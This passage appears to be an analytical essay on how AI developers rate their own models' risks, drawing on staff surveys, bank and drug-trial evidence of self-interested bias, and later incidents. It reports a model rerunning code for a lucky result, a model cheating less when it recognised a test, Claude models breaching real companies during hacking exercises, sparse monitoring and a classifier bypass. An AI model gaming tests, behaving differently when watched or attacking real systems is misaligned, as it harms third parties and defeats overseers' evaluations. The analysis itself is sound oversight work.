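Two months later, Anthropic had to make the same judgement about Claude Mythos Preview. By then, all the recent models passed nearly all the automated tests for ruling out research ability, and Anthropic stopped using them to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Of the 18 people it surveyed, one thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, and four thought Mythos Preview had a 50 per cent chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding.

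This time Anthropic did not follow up with anyone, although it suspected that a clarifying conversation would have lowered the numbers, as it had for Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave no reason for the change. METR had sent it a draft list of criticisms on March 25, 13 days before the card came out.

The initial answers give a fairer comparison of the two models than the published results, which seem to show a sharp rise from none of 16 people for Opus 4.6 to four of 18 for Mythos Preview. The published Opus 4.6 figure is from after the follow-up, whereas there was no follow-up for Mythos Preview.

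| Model | High answers at first | High answers after follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 of 16 (31%) | 0 of 16, with one person not directly answering |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 of 18 (22%) | No follow-up |

If the person who thought a replacement already existed was not among the four, the figure for Mythos Preview is five of 18, or 28 per cent. Either way, the figure from the initial answers didn't rise. But Mythos Preview was clearly better at research. Outside testers gave both models an unpublished machine-learning problem, and Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the problem's five main insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two.

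Chance could explain the lack of a rise, since both groups were small. Staff may also have raised their standards as they got used to better models. Whatever the reason, a survey that can't register such a large improvement is little help in noticing when a model approaches a threshold.

Anthropic gave the survey less weight in this decision. It relied mainly on the opinion of its Responsible Scaling Officer, who had talked to employees and watched how they used the model. The company admitted that outsiders would find it hard to examine the basis for this opinion, so it published examples of the model's failures to help them. In one, Mythos Preview had finished making a program faster but went on to run about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to try to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic had searched for failures like this, so the examples don't show how common such failures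 were, but they give readers more specific evidence than a count of 18 opinions.

### Were Anthropic's staff four times as productive?

Technical staff also estimated how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity compared with having no AI. The geometric mean, which is less affected by very high answers than the ordinary mean, was about fourfold. For Opus 4.6, the median gain was 100 per cent, or a doubling. The two figures aren't directly comparable because they are different kinds of average and came from different samples.

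Anthropic estimated that the productivity gain staff reported less than doubled the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. It estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what staff reported.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes both numbers. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, took "four times as productive" to mean that AI helps the company as much as having its employees work four times as fast without it. It thought a fourfold gain very unlikely and guessed, with low confidence, that the figure was about 1.55. It also believed that well-informed Anthropic employees would give a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

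Redwood also calculated how much such a gain would speed up progress. It assumed that about two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one third from using more computing power to train models. If staff work L times as fast and computing power stays the same, the overall speed-up is

⅔ × Lᵃ + ⅓

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much research depends on people's work. Redwood's preferred value was 0.55, but it considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

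| Value of a | Speed-up if staff work 4 times as fast | How much faster staff must work to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.8 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

Anthropic would be close to its threshold with Redwood's preferred value and past it with the highest. Anthropic's figure of 40 requires a value of about 0.25, which is below Redwood's range. The company may have had good reasons for using a value this low, but it did not publish its model. The calculation shows that the same survey result can lead to either rating, depending on an assumption that readers couldn't check. It doesn't show that Anthropic had reached the threshold, because Redwood's values are also judgements.

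Redwood allowed for a more charitable reading, in which staff were only reporting a general impression. A survey answer of 40 might well then correspond to a doubling of progress, but we could learn very little about the current pace from an answer of 4. The later polls support some scepticism about the numbers. With Redwood's preferred value, the 12-fold productivity staff reported in October would make progress about three times as fast, whereas METR estimated it was about twice as fast.

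Redwood asked Anthropic to publish the question, report how long people had spent on it, and explain what its senior staff believed. It also suggested that an outside organisation run such surveys. METR had asked for a larger sample, but Redwood cared more about finding people who understood exactly what each measure of productivity meant, even if they weren't representative. The Opus 4.6 survey supports Redwood's view, because Anthropic said that several respondents had answered a different question from the one it meant to ask. Adding more people who misunderstood the question would not have improved the result.

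### Growing doubt and a new measure

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with "less confidence than for any prior model". Its confidence fell again in the August 2026 risk report. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, but the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. By then, Claude was writing a large majority of the code the company added to its products.

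It isn't clear whether the risk label rose as well. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but with noticeably less conviction. In February, however, the overall rating was "very low", so "low" in August would be an increase. The confusion may come from Anthropic's wording, because elsewhere in the February section it called the same risk "low for the time being".

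In September, Anthropic introduced an index of research automation, which estimates how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share was under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August. If the February figure is right, it supports the conclusion about Opus 4.6 better than the survey did, because it describes work the model had done rather than what people thought it might do.

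However, Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and AI judges' leniency towards related models could make the index too high. A constant bias would affect the index's level much more than its trend. If Anthropic changed the judge between months, that could explain part of the rise.

The index also doesn't measure how much faster research has become. If tasks are done one after another and the 26 per cent that Claude leads now takes no time, the work overall is only 1.35 times as fast. The real speed-up could be larger, since Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, since Claude's work takes time and people have to supervise it. Redwood had already warned that the fraction of work done by AI is hard to convert into a productivity gain.

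### Which recommendations did Anthropic adopt?

METR made its recommendations on surveys too late to expect much change in the one on Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's account of that survey is still a useful comparison. The sample grew from 16 people to 18, which makes almost no statistical difference. Anthropic again reported answers in relation to a 50 per cent chance, so a reader still can't tell whether the other 14 people thought 1 per cent or 45 per cent. METR had also asked for details of what access respondents had to the model and for how long, but the card contains none. Anthropic didn't publish the questions, so outsiders can't check whether it made the wording more neutral.

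Anthropic made more progress on finding other evidence. METR had suggested tracking earlier signs of change, such as how efficient algorithms are becoming and how much the company spends on research. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced a measure that combines scores from many tests and compares the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The recent rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where Anthropic divided the two periods. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the change to human research.

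This measure is less of an early warning than METR wanted. Anthropic itself noted that it is retrospective, because a model's scores reflect the help its developers had from earlier models. It gave this as one reason not to count the acceleration against Mythos Preview. Redwood replied that this argument seemed backwards, since a large speed-up from weaker models would be a reason to expect an even larger one from a stronger model. The September index is closer to what METR wanted because it directly tracks the use of AI in research, although it isn't one of the measures METR suggested.

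The easiest of METR's recommendations to carry out was adding a lower answer option to the questionnaire. Anthropic would then have learned whether the staff it relied on thought the risk was "very low" or merely less likely than not, though the change would not have made them better at predicting what Opus 4.6 could do.

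## Does a developer's own interest change its ratings?

In the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic double-checked the answers that could have led to more expensive safeguards, although it also had an innocent reason to check them. A higher rating usually takes more of a developer's time or money, because it can delay a release or require stronger protection. If staff use their discretion to avoid high ratings more often than to reach them, ratings will be too low on average, even if everyone believes what they write.

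Staff use discretion when they choose tests, decide when to stop testing, word a threshold or interpret an ambiguous result. Suppose a model is exactly at a threshold, so its score is above the threshold half the time by chance. If staff accept the first score, the model has a 50 per cent chance of getting the higher rating. If they rerun the test whenever the score is high, and give the higher rating only if the second score is also high, the chance falls to 25 per cent. Each rerun would look responsible, but checking only one side biases the result, as with the survey.

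The effects of small choices also add up, unless they shift the estimate in different directions and partly cancel out. Four choices that each lower an estimate of a model's ability by 5 per cent lower it by about 19 per cent together.

Confirmation bias can have the same effect on people with nothing to gain. To isolate the effect of self-interest, researchers have to compare a company's judgements when it benefits from a low estimate with its judgements when it doesn't. Economists have done this with banks.

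### Banks that estimate their own risk

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called equity capital, which absorbs losses. Under the international Basel rules, riskier banks need more equity, and large banks can use their own models to estimate their risk. Equity is expensive to raise, so a bank gains from a low estimate.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, studied value-at-risk, an estimate that a bank's daily trading loss should exceed on only one day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so if the estimate is accurate, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter, however risky the bank's trading is.

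The sample contained 497 quarterly observations of large American, Canadian and European banks from 2002 to 2013. On average, the banks exceeded their estimates 0.54 times a quarter, which suggests no overall bias. But when a bank started a quarter with equity one standard deviation lower, it exceeded its estimate 1.17 more times that quarter. The analysis adjusted for lasting differences between banks and for shocks that affected all of them.

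Poor models might still explain this result if the banks that lost the most capital in the 2008 crisis also had the most outdated models. Begley and colleagues tested this using a regulatory rule. A bank whose losses exceed its estimate up to four times in a year is in the Green zone. A fifth breach moves it into the Yellow zone, which brings closer scrutiny and higher capital requirements. A bank in the Yellow zone already faces many of these consequences, so it has less to lose from another low estimate. Banks just over the Yellow threshold had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just under it. A bank with five breaches may have a slightly worse model than a bank with four, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

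In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared different banks' estimates of the chance that the same firm would default within a year. In the same year, the estimates were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they determined how much capital the bank needed. The comparison was possible because large German banks moved their loans in stages, from 2007, to new rules that based capital on the banks' own estimates. Supervisors had to approve each model first, so a firm could have one loan from a bank whose estimate of its risk already counted towards capital and another from a bank whose estimate didn't.

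The loans with lower estimates had similar or higher losses and interest rates, so the people who priced them seem to have understood the risk better than the reported estimates implied. The banks don't appear to have lowered their estimates for existing loans, which didn't change significantly when the loans moved to the new rules. The underestimation was worse for loans issued after the reform. Behn and colleagues suggest that the reform changed the banks' incentives, which made their models less accurate. The link between capital requirements and actual losses was also weaker where banks had more discretion.

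*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) found a similar pattern in American data on 15 large banks that had shares in the same loans. Banks with less capital reported lower chances of default, by up to one percentage point, when the average estimate was about 2.5 per cent. The pattern remained after Plosser and Santos adjusted for each bank's lasting characteristics, such as a lack of caution that might lead it both to hold less capital and to judge borrowers more generously. It was stronger for loans to private companies, where banks have more discretion. The study compared each bank's estimate with the median for that loan, so it couldn't detect an error that all the banks shared.

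### Drug companies that pay for their own trials

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared manufacturer-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as the others to report that a product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion.

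Poor methods don't seem to be the reason. The industry-funded studies did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, such as how they assigned patients to groups, and did better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But companies may choose to fund studies of products that are more likely to work, and the review can't rule this out.

In industry-funded studies, the conclusions also matched the findings only 0.83 times as often as in other studies, though this figure comes from just six papers. This result is harder to attribute to better drugs, which should improve the findings and the conclusions together.

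Animal research on statins, which lower cholesterol, shows the same split. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found smaller measured benefits in the industry-funded studies. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies favoured the drug in their conclusions, compared with 21 of the 28 others. The samples are small, so the difference in conclusions could be due to chance. If it is real, the industry-funded studies interpreted their results more favourably despite measuring smaller benefits. Companies have a good reason to want accurate measurements from animals, because they have to decide whether to pay for human trials.

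A trial's results may also depend on whether industry shares the funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 per cent of trials favoured the sponsor's product when industry was the only funder, compared with 80 per cent when others also paid. Trials of different products may attract different funders, so the gap can't be attributed to funding alone.

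The University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) lists steps where a sponsor can influence a study, including framing the question, designing and running the study, analysing the data, choosing which results to report, and putting a favourable "spin" on the conclusions. An AI developer controls most of these steps when it tests its own model.

### How much of this applies to AI?

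None of these studies examined AI ratings, so they don't show that AI ratings are biased in the same way. To test for this bias directly, researchers would need several people or companies to rate the same model, with only some of them worse off if the rating is high. They could also check whether later evidence shows that ratings were too low when a release was especially valuable, such as just after a competitor's release. A frontier developer makes only a few ratings a year, so researchers would have far fewer to compare than the bank studies did.

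The conditions that produced bias in banks are also present in AI companies. A developer knows more about its model than outsiders do, has discretion over the rating and has a reason to keep it low. In one respect, it is under less pressure than a bank to be accurate. Trading losses can show within days that a bank's estimate was wrong, but nobody can quickly check a "very low" rating for the risk of catastrophe. However, a frontier model also attracts far more public attention than a bank's estimate for one borrower. There is no sound way to convert a 22 per cent understatement of default risk into a correction for AI ratings.

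Even so, the comparison suggests that bias should be stronger in ratings that automatically trigger expensive safeguards, and stronger in broad judgements than under fixed rules. Anthropic's move from test-based thresholds towards an overall assessment of risk gave its staff more discretion, although they had few alternatives once models were scoring near the maximum on the tests. The statin studies suggest that bias may be weaker when the company itself would suffer from a mistake. Developers have a strong interest in knowing whether a model will sabotage their research, but most of the harm from a biological attack would fall on other people.

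### When a competitor releases a similar model

A developer can also keep a high rating but relax the safeguards that go with it. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks explicitly or implicitly considered competitors' models when assessing their own. The six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

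OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI says such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the risk. Before making a change, it must rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy at the time had a similar clause. Anthropic argued that its own contribution to the danger would be small, and promised to press the US government for regulation if it used the clause. In 2023, it had allowed such an exception only in an "extreme emergency".

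These arguments make sense if attackers can already get equally good help elsewhere and know about it. But a company rarely knows how capable a competitor's model is or how well that model's safeguards work. Self-interest would push the company to overestimate the capability and underestimate the safeguards, because either error would justify weaker protection. Williams and colleagues also point out that some risks grow with the number of dangerous models. If two models each have an independent 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is almost 2 per cent.

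Under Meta's framework, competitors can affect a model's rating as well as its safeguards, because a model counts as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Suppose an attacker has a 1 per cent chance of success without AI and a 3 per cent chance with any one of five similar models. Each company could correctly argue that the attacker would do equally well without its model. None of the five would be rated critical, even though together they had tripled the attacker's chance of success.

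Standards can also weaken gradually. If each new model may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the riskiest one already available, ten such releases can multiply the risk by about 2.6. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer would prevent this if every company made and kept it. Williams and colleagues don't describe any case in which a company has used one of these clauses.

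### Why do companies reword their thresholds?

Rewording a threshold can change a model's rating, so a developer's self-interest could affect the wording too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. Google DeepMind and xAI changed their frameworks during the study, so the old and new versions could be compared.

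| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, AI research | Substantial acceleration, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, cybersecurity | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind, weapons | Specific abilities, such as providing scientific protocols | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
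| xAI, outside testing | Outside experts test the safeguards | xAI "may" give outside experts unredacted publications |
| xAI, law enforcement | Notify "immediately" | "May notify" |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes. Other companies have given reasons for theirs. In 2026, Anthropic published a long explanation when it dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally. It also reworded its threshold for AI research to remove an ambiguity. OpenAI linked its rewrite to its models' progress towards the thresholds.

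Companies may reword thresholds as their models get close to them out of self-interest, or because staff didn't notice that a threshold was ambiguous until they had to rate a borderline model. The direction of the changes would be better evidence than their timing, since honest corrections should make some thresholds stricter and others looser. All the changes in the table made a framework weaker or less specific, but SaferAI presented them as examples of weakening, so they aren't a representative sample.

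The two groups also interpret one of Google's changes differently. Williams and colleagues note that the later version removed a line under which Google's adoption of the protocols could depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Stelling and colleagues say the same version introduced a competitor clause, which lets Google weigh the added risk of a release against what competitors have already released. Both could be right if Google dropped a general condition and added a narrower one.

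Some people defend flexible frameworks because rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. The German bank study supports this argument, since banks' risk estimates were lower where those estimates determined capital requirements. If a High rating forces a company to stop work, its staff have a strong reason to avoid giving one. Removing the automatic consequence might lead staff to rate more honestly, but the ratings would protect people only if the company still acted on them.

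### Who inside the company can object?

Banks and other high-risk industries often separate the people who assess a risk from those who profit from taking it. SaferAI scored the 12 AI frameworks on 65 criteria based on such practices. The median overall score was 18 per cent, and Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent.

One criterion was whether a framework gives anyone a formal role in challenging management. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored 10 per cent or less. OpenAI was one of three companies with the highest score, 50 per cent, because of its Safety Advisory Group, but its leadership can make decisions without the group. Anthropic, which scored 25 per cent, asks for internal and external feedback but has no permanent group whose job is to disagree.

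Anthropic scored much higher, 90 per cent, on whether employees can speak up. Its staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy, and the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. But an employee who thinks a "low" risk should be "medium" may have no breach to report, because the policy doesn't define those terms precisely.

Anthropic was also the only company with a dedicated executive for these risks, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether this officer makes the decisions or checks them. Mythos Preview's rating on AI research was based mainly on the officer's own opinion, so the officer could hardly have checked it independently.

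SaferAI scored only documents, so a company may handle disagreement better or worse than its framework suggests. The scores are also judgements on an ordinal scale. This assessment and the analysis of competitor clauses show that companies have room to favour a convenient rating, and that most frameworks have few internal checks to stop them. Neither tests whether the companies' ratings are too low.

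### Reasons to rate a model too high

Self-interest can also favour a higher rating. People will blame the staff member who cleared a model if someone later uses it in an attack, but few will notice if a model had more protection than it needed. Williams and colleagues argue that a reputation for safety can attract customers, partners and employees. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 before it had determined whether the model required them. The company could have avoided this precautionary rating if it had only wanted to save money.

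The banks also appear to have overstated their risk from 2002 to 2006, when their losses exceeded their value-at-risk only 0.09 times a quarter, about a seventh of the expected rate. Calm markets may explain some of this. From 2007 to 2009, when capital was scarce, losses exceeded value-at-risk 1.52 times a quarter, more than twice the expected rate. These errors offset each other in the average over all the years.

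If a company recognises a danger and later weakens its safeguards, it can't easily claim in court that the harm was unforeseeable. This legal risk gives it a reason to keep the safeguards after giving a high rating, but also a reason not to record the danger in the first place. Blaming competitors might not help, because courts in some jurisdictions can hold several companies liable for the same harm, even if no single company could have prevented it by being more careful.

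California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. The law may also encourage vague commitments, since a company is less likely to break a promise to act "as appropriate" than a promise to act at a stated score.

Critics of AI companies often claim that alarming ratings are advertising, because a model that could break into well-defended computers must also be good at ordinary programming. A rough test of this claim is whether a rating comes with burdens for the company, since a company that only wanted publicity would prefer alarming statements with few of them. OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra came with stricter security and paused research, so publicity alone is a poor explanation, though the company could still have benefited from the attention.

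Anthropic's two statements in November 2026 about its AI research threshold fit the advertising theory better. It gave the lower rating in the system card, where the rating affects safeguards. It gave the higher one to potential investors, who also learned from it how powerful the company expected its next models to be. But companies have a legal reason to warn investors about risks, and the policy includes expected acceleration. Either could explain the difference even if Anthropic had no wish to impress investors.

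## Have ratings of AI models turned out too low or too high?

Developers can rate their models too low out of self-interest or too high out of fear of blame, but only later evidence can show whether a particular rating was wrong. There is little evidence so far. Most of the harms that developers rate have never happened, so nobody can count how often the ratings were right. The evidence comes from a few cases in which researchers later ran a trial, a developer found a mistake in its own assessment, or a model did something its testers had not planned.

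### Why tests tend to show too little

Mistakes in capability elicitation tend to make a model look weaker than it is, because poor tools or too little time can hide an ability during a test but can't create one the model lacks.

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts. Testers who try ten times have a 40 per cent chance of seeing it succeed at least once, and testers who try 100 times have a 99 per cent chance. Once the model is on sale, thousands of people can keep trying for months, often with better software than the testers had.

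Saturated tests hide progress too, which is why Anthropic was less confident in its August assessment of the unreleased Model 2, Axios reports.

A high score can still overstate the danger, for instance if the model saw the answers during training. Poor elicitation biases scores downward, but inferring real-world danger from a score can lead to an estimate that is too low or too high.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but in only 1 per cent of the tests it recognises, and that it recognises 80 per cent of tests. If it treats the rest as real, testers will observe a rate of

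0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

which is less than a third of the real one.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an experiment in which staff trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue reward, and it cheated more on a programming test. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, the model cheated significantly less when staff presented the same test as a check for cheating, and it often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour. Because staff had trained this model to pursue reward unusually strongly, the experiment doesn't show how common the effect is in released models.

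Anthropic argues that its assessments of a model's alignment are only partly undermined when the model recognizes that it is being tested. Mowshowitz thinks they would be undermined much more if the model were dangerously misaligned, which is what the assessments are meant to detect.

### High ratings without proof

Developers can allow for hidden abilities with precautionary ratings. Anthropic had been able to clearly rule out that each earlier model had reached the threshold for help with weapons. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, so it applied its stricter protections to that model in May 2025.

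In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks by itself, as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cybersecurity in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI later called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model it had "treated as High capability" in cybersecurity, which leaves open whether the model actually had that level of capability.

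Whether such a rating is a good decision depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, C the cost of a needless safeguard and L the loss from a missing one. By the same reasoning that gave the earlier 5 per cent cutoff, the developer should act as if the model has crossed the threshold when

p > C/(C + L)

If L is 99 times C, a model should get the higher rating when its chance of being dangerous is above 1 per cent. A model with a 3 per cent chance should therefore get the higher rating, even though it is probably below the threshold.

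The line moves when C or L changes, even if the model stays the same. After the launch of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retrained its biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests. If that halved C, the line would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, and a weaker model would qualify for the higher category. Self-interest can raise the line. A company that counted only a tenth of L, because the rest would fall on other people, would wait until p was above 9 per cent before choosing the higher category.

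The rule also assumes that the safeguard prevents the whole loss. If the safeguard prevents only a share e of the loss, and costs C whether or not the model is dangerous, it is worth adding when p is above C/(eL). In this example, a safeguard that prevents half the loss is worth adding when p is above about 2 per cent.

A precautionary rating misleads readers who take it for an estimate of risk. If a company labels every model with at least a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous, a model with a 3 per cent chance gets the same label as one with a 90 per cent chance. Readers who think the label means the company believes the model is dangerous will worry too much about the first model and may not notice that the second is much more likely to be dangerous. If many harmless models get the label, they may also decide that the company exaggerates and ignore a later warning based on direct evidence.

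This ambiguity can last a long time. Benzinga reports that in August 2026, fifteen months after the release of Opus 4, Anthropic was acting as though its models could significantly help people seeking chemical or biological weapons. Staff may have become much more confident of this since 2025, but one can't tell from the precautions alone.

### A laboratory trial with novices

The best check on the biological ratings from 2025 is the randomised trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which AI helped novices much less than forecasters had expected. Hong and colleagues ran the trial from June to August 2025, around the time OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent. They used the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

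Most of the novices were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, though few had much laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They knew their goals but had no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The core sequence was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

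Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) completed the sequence, so the trial could easily have missed a large effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6 per cent completion rate, the researchers would have needed roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

Partial progress was more informative. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Using one statistical model for all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it carries less weight than one planned in advance.

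Participants' conversations with the models help explain the small effect. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often produced the wrong sequences or recommended the wrong reagents for assembling DNA. Both groups considered YouTube the most helpful resource. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

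As an estimate of how much these models helped beginners, "High" was probably too high by a demanding standard. Mowshowitz isn't very worried by a figure of 1.4, but he would worry about something more like tenfold help, or models that let people do what they previously couldn't do at all. The trial's interval makes tenfold help on a typical task very unlikely. But OpenAI's threshold doesn't give a number for "meaningful" assistance, and the trial doesn't rule out an effect of more than double.

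The trial doesn't show that the ratings were wrong as decisions either. Anthropic and OpenAI had to decide before anyone had the results, so it is fair to judge them by whether p was above the line at the time. Even after the trial, p could have stayed above the line. Suppose staff put p at 10 per cent beforehand, and the result was five times as likely if the models were below the threshold as if they were above it. By Bayes' rule, the odds would fall from 1 to 9 to 1 to 45, a probability of about 2.2 per cent, which is still above a line of 1 per cent.

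The trial's result is weaker evidence about later models. They may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, and people may be better at using them. But the practical obstacles may remain, because a better chatbot still can't do the lab work for its user. The participants were also beginners who worked alone, and someone with more training might benefit more or less than they did. The trial is not evidence about OpenAI's rating of GPT-5.3-Codex, which was for cybersecurity.

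Reports of misuse help show whether people try to use models for harm. In September, Anthropic (2026) reported that the activity it had disrupted since December 2025 included biological misuse, and WDBO reports that one person asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Anthropic selected the most notable cases, so they don't show how common such attempts are. A request also doesn't show that the model could have supplied what the person lacked. None of the cases involved Fable or Mythos models, except one of illicit copying. Stronger safeguards or more limited access to those models could explain this.

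### Anthropic corrects an earlier rating

The clearest case of under-rating is the February rating for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic retroactively changed from "very low" to "low". It made the change because staff had discovered a gap in the safeguards, not because they had found the models to be more capable than they had thought.

Classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms through which contractors give feedback on Claude. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted eleven months, during which around 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these people, and many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging, so no flagged conversation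 reached a reviewer. Anthropic's February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

In the rough formula for added risk, n × (p₁ − p₀) × h, staff had effectively assumed that everyone was using a model with working safeguards. For these 50,000 people, p₁ should have been the chance of success using a model that had no working safeguards.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during the gap for signs of misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 random red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

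The sample of red-teaming transcripts is a weak point in this search. Anthropic acknowledged that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Dangerous requests would have attracted the least suspicion in that role, yet staff read only 30 of about 378 red-teaming transcripts. They found no misuse in those 30, which were chosen at random. The true number among the 378 may well be zero, but at the 95 per cent level the result is compatible with up to about 34 cases.

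Anthropic raised the rating mainly because the gap suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The company had already learned of one such issue in April. Contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, and for about two weeks the key gave access to Mythos Preview without biological classifiers.

One upward correction doesn't prove that a company's ratings tend to be too low. A sound rating already allows for the chance of undiscovered gaps, so it should fall slightly when a search for gaps finds none and rise sharply when the search finds one. But the February report left out the feedback platforms, which suggests that Anthropic had allowed too little for such gaps.

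The gap also weakened the precautionary rating from 2025. The gap began in May of that year, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers. On this traffic, the share of the loss that the classifiers could prevent, e, was zero, however well staff had judged the danger.

### Breaches during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises in an outside partner's test environment. The models' prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet.

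| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target; reached a database with several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the system was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | Considered the possibility but decided it was in a simulation |
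| Unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

These breaches don't show that Anthropic underrated the models' hacking ability, because the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. The harm was also far less severe than the catastrophes that the company's misalignment rating covers. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about where they were.

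The incidents are stronger evidence about the company's ability to notice problems. The earliest happened in April, the same month Anthropic rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low. Staff found the breaches in late July, when they reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote that nothing in the company's answers suggested that its own systems would ever have caught the breaches. Mowshowitz makes the same objection to the August risk report, in which Anthropic relies on staff noticing serious misbehaviour.

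Limited monitoring may be part of the reason. rud.is reports that the incidents behind the higher misalignment rating all happened on one type of internal traffic, and that Anthropic's monitors checked only 0.2 per cent of it. If the monitors sampled each step independently, they would have only an 18 per cent chance of checking at least one step in a run of 100.

Six runs led to a breach, or about 1 in 23,500. But Casar complained that Anthropic had not fully explained which models, periods and kinds of test the total covered, so the rate for a particular model or test could be much higher.

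The breaches also complicate the concern about test recognition, since these models often behaved worse because they believed they were in a test. Someone who watches a model attack everything it can reach in a simulation may therefore overestimate how readily it would attack a real company. That belief can't fully excuse Opus 4.7, which recognised that the system was real in all four of its runs but never stopped because of it.

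According to rud.is, Anthropic raised its misalignment rating mainly because of another set of tests, in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access and removed the normal safeguards. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, a model took action against real targets. Most of these actions came from Mythos 5. The Next Web reports that senior Anthropic staff argued both for and against the higher rating.

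### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

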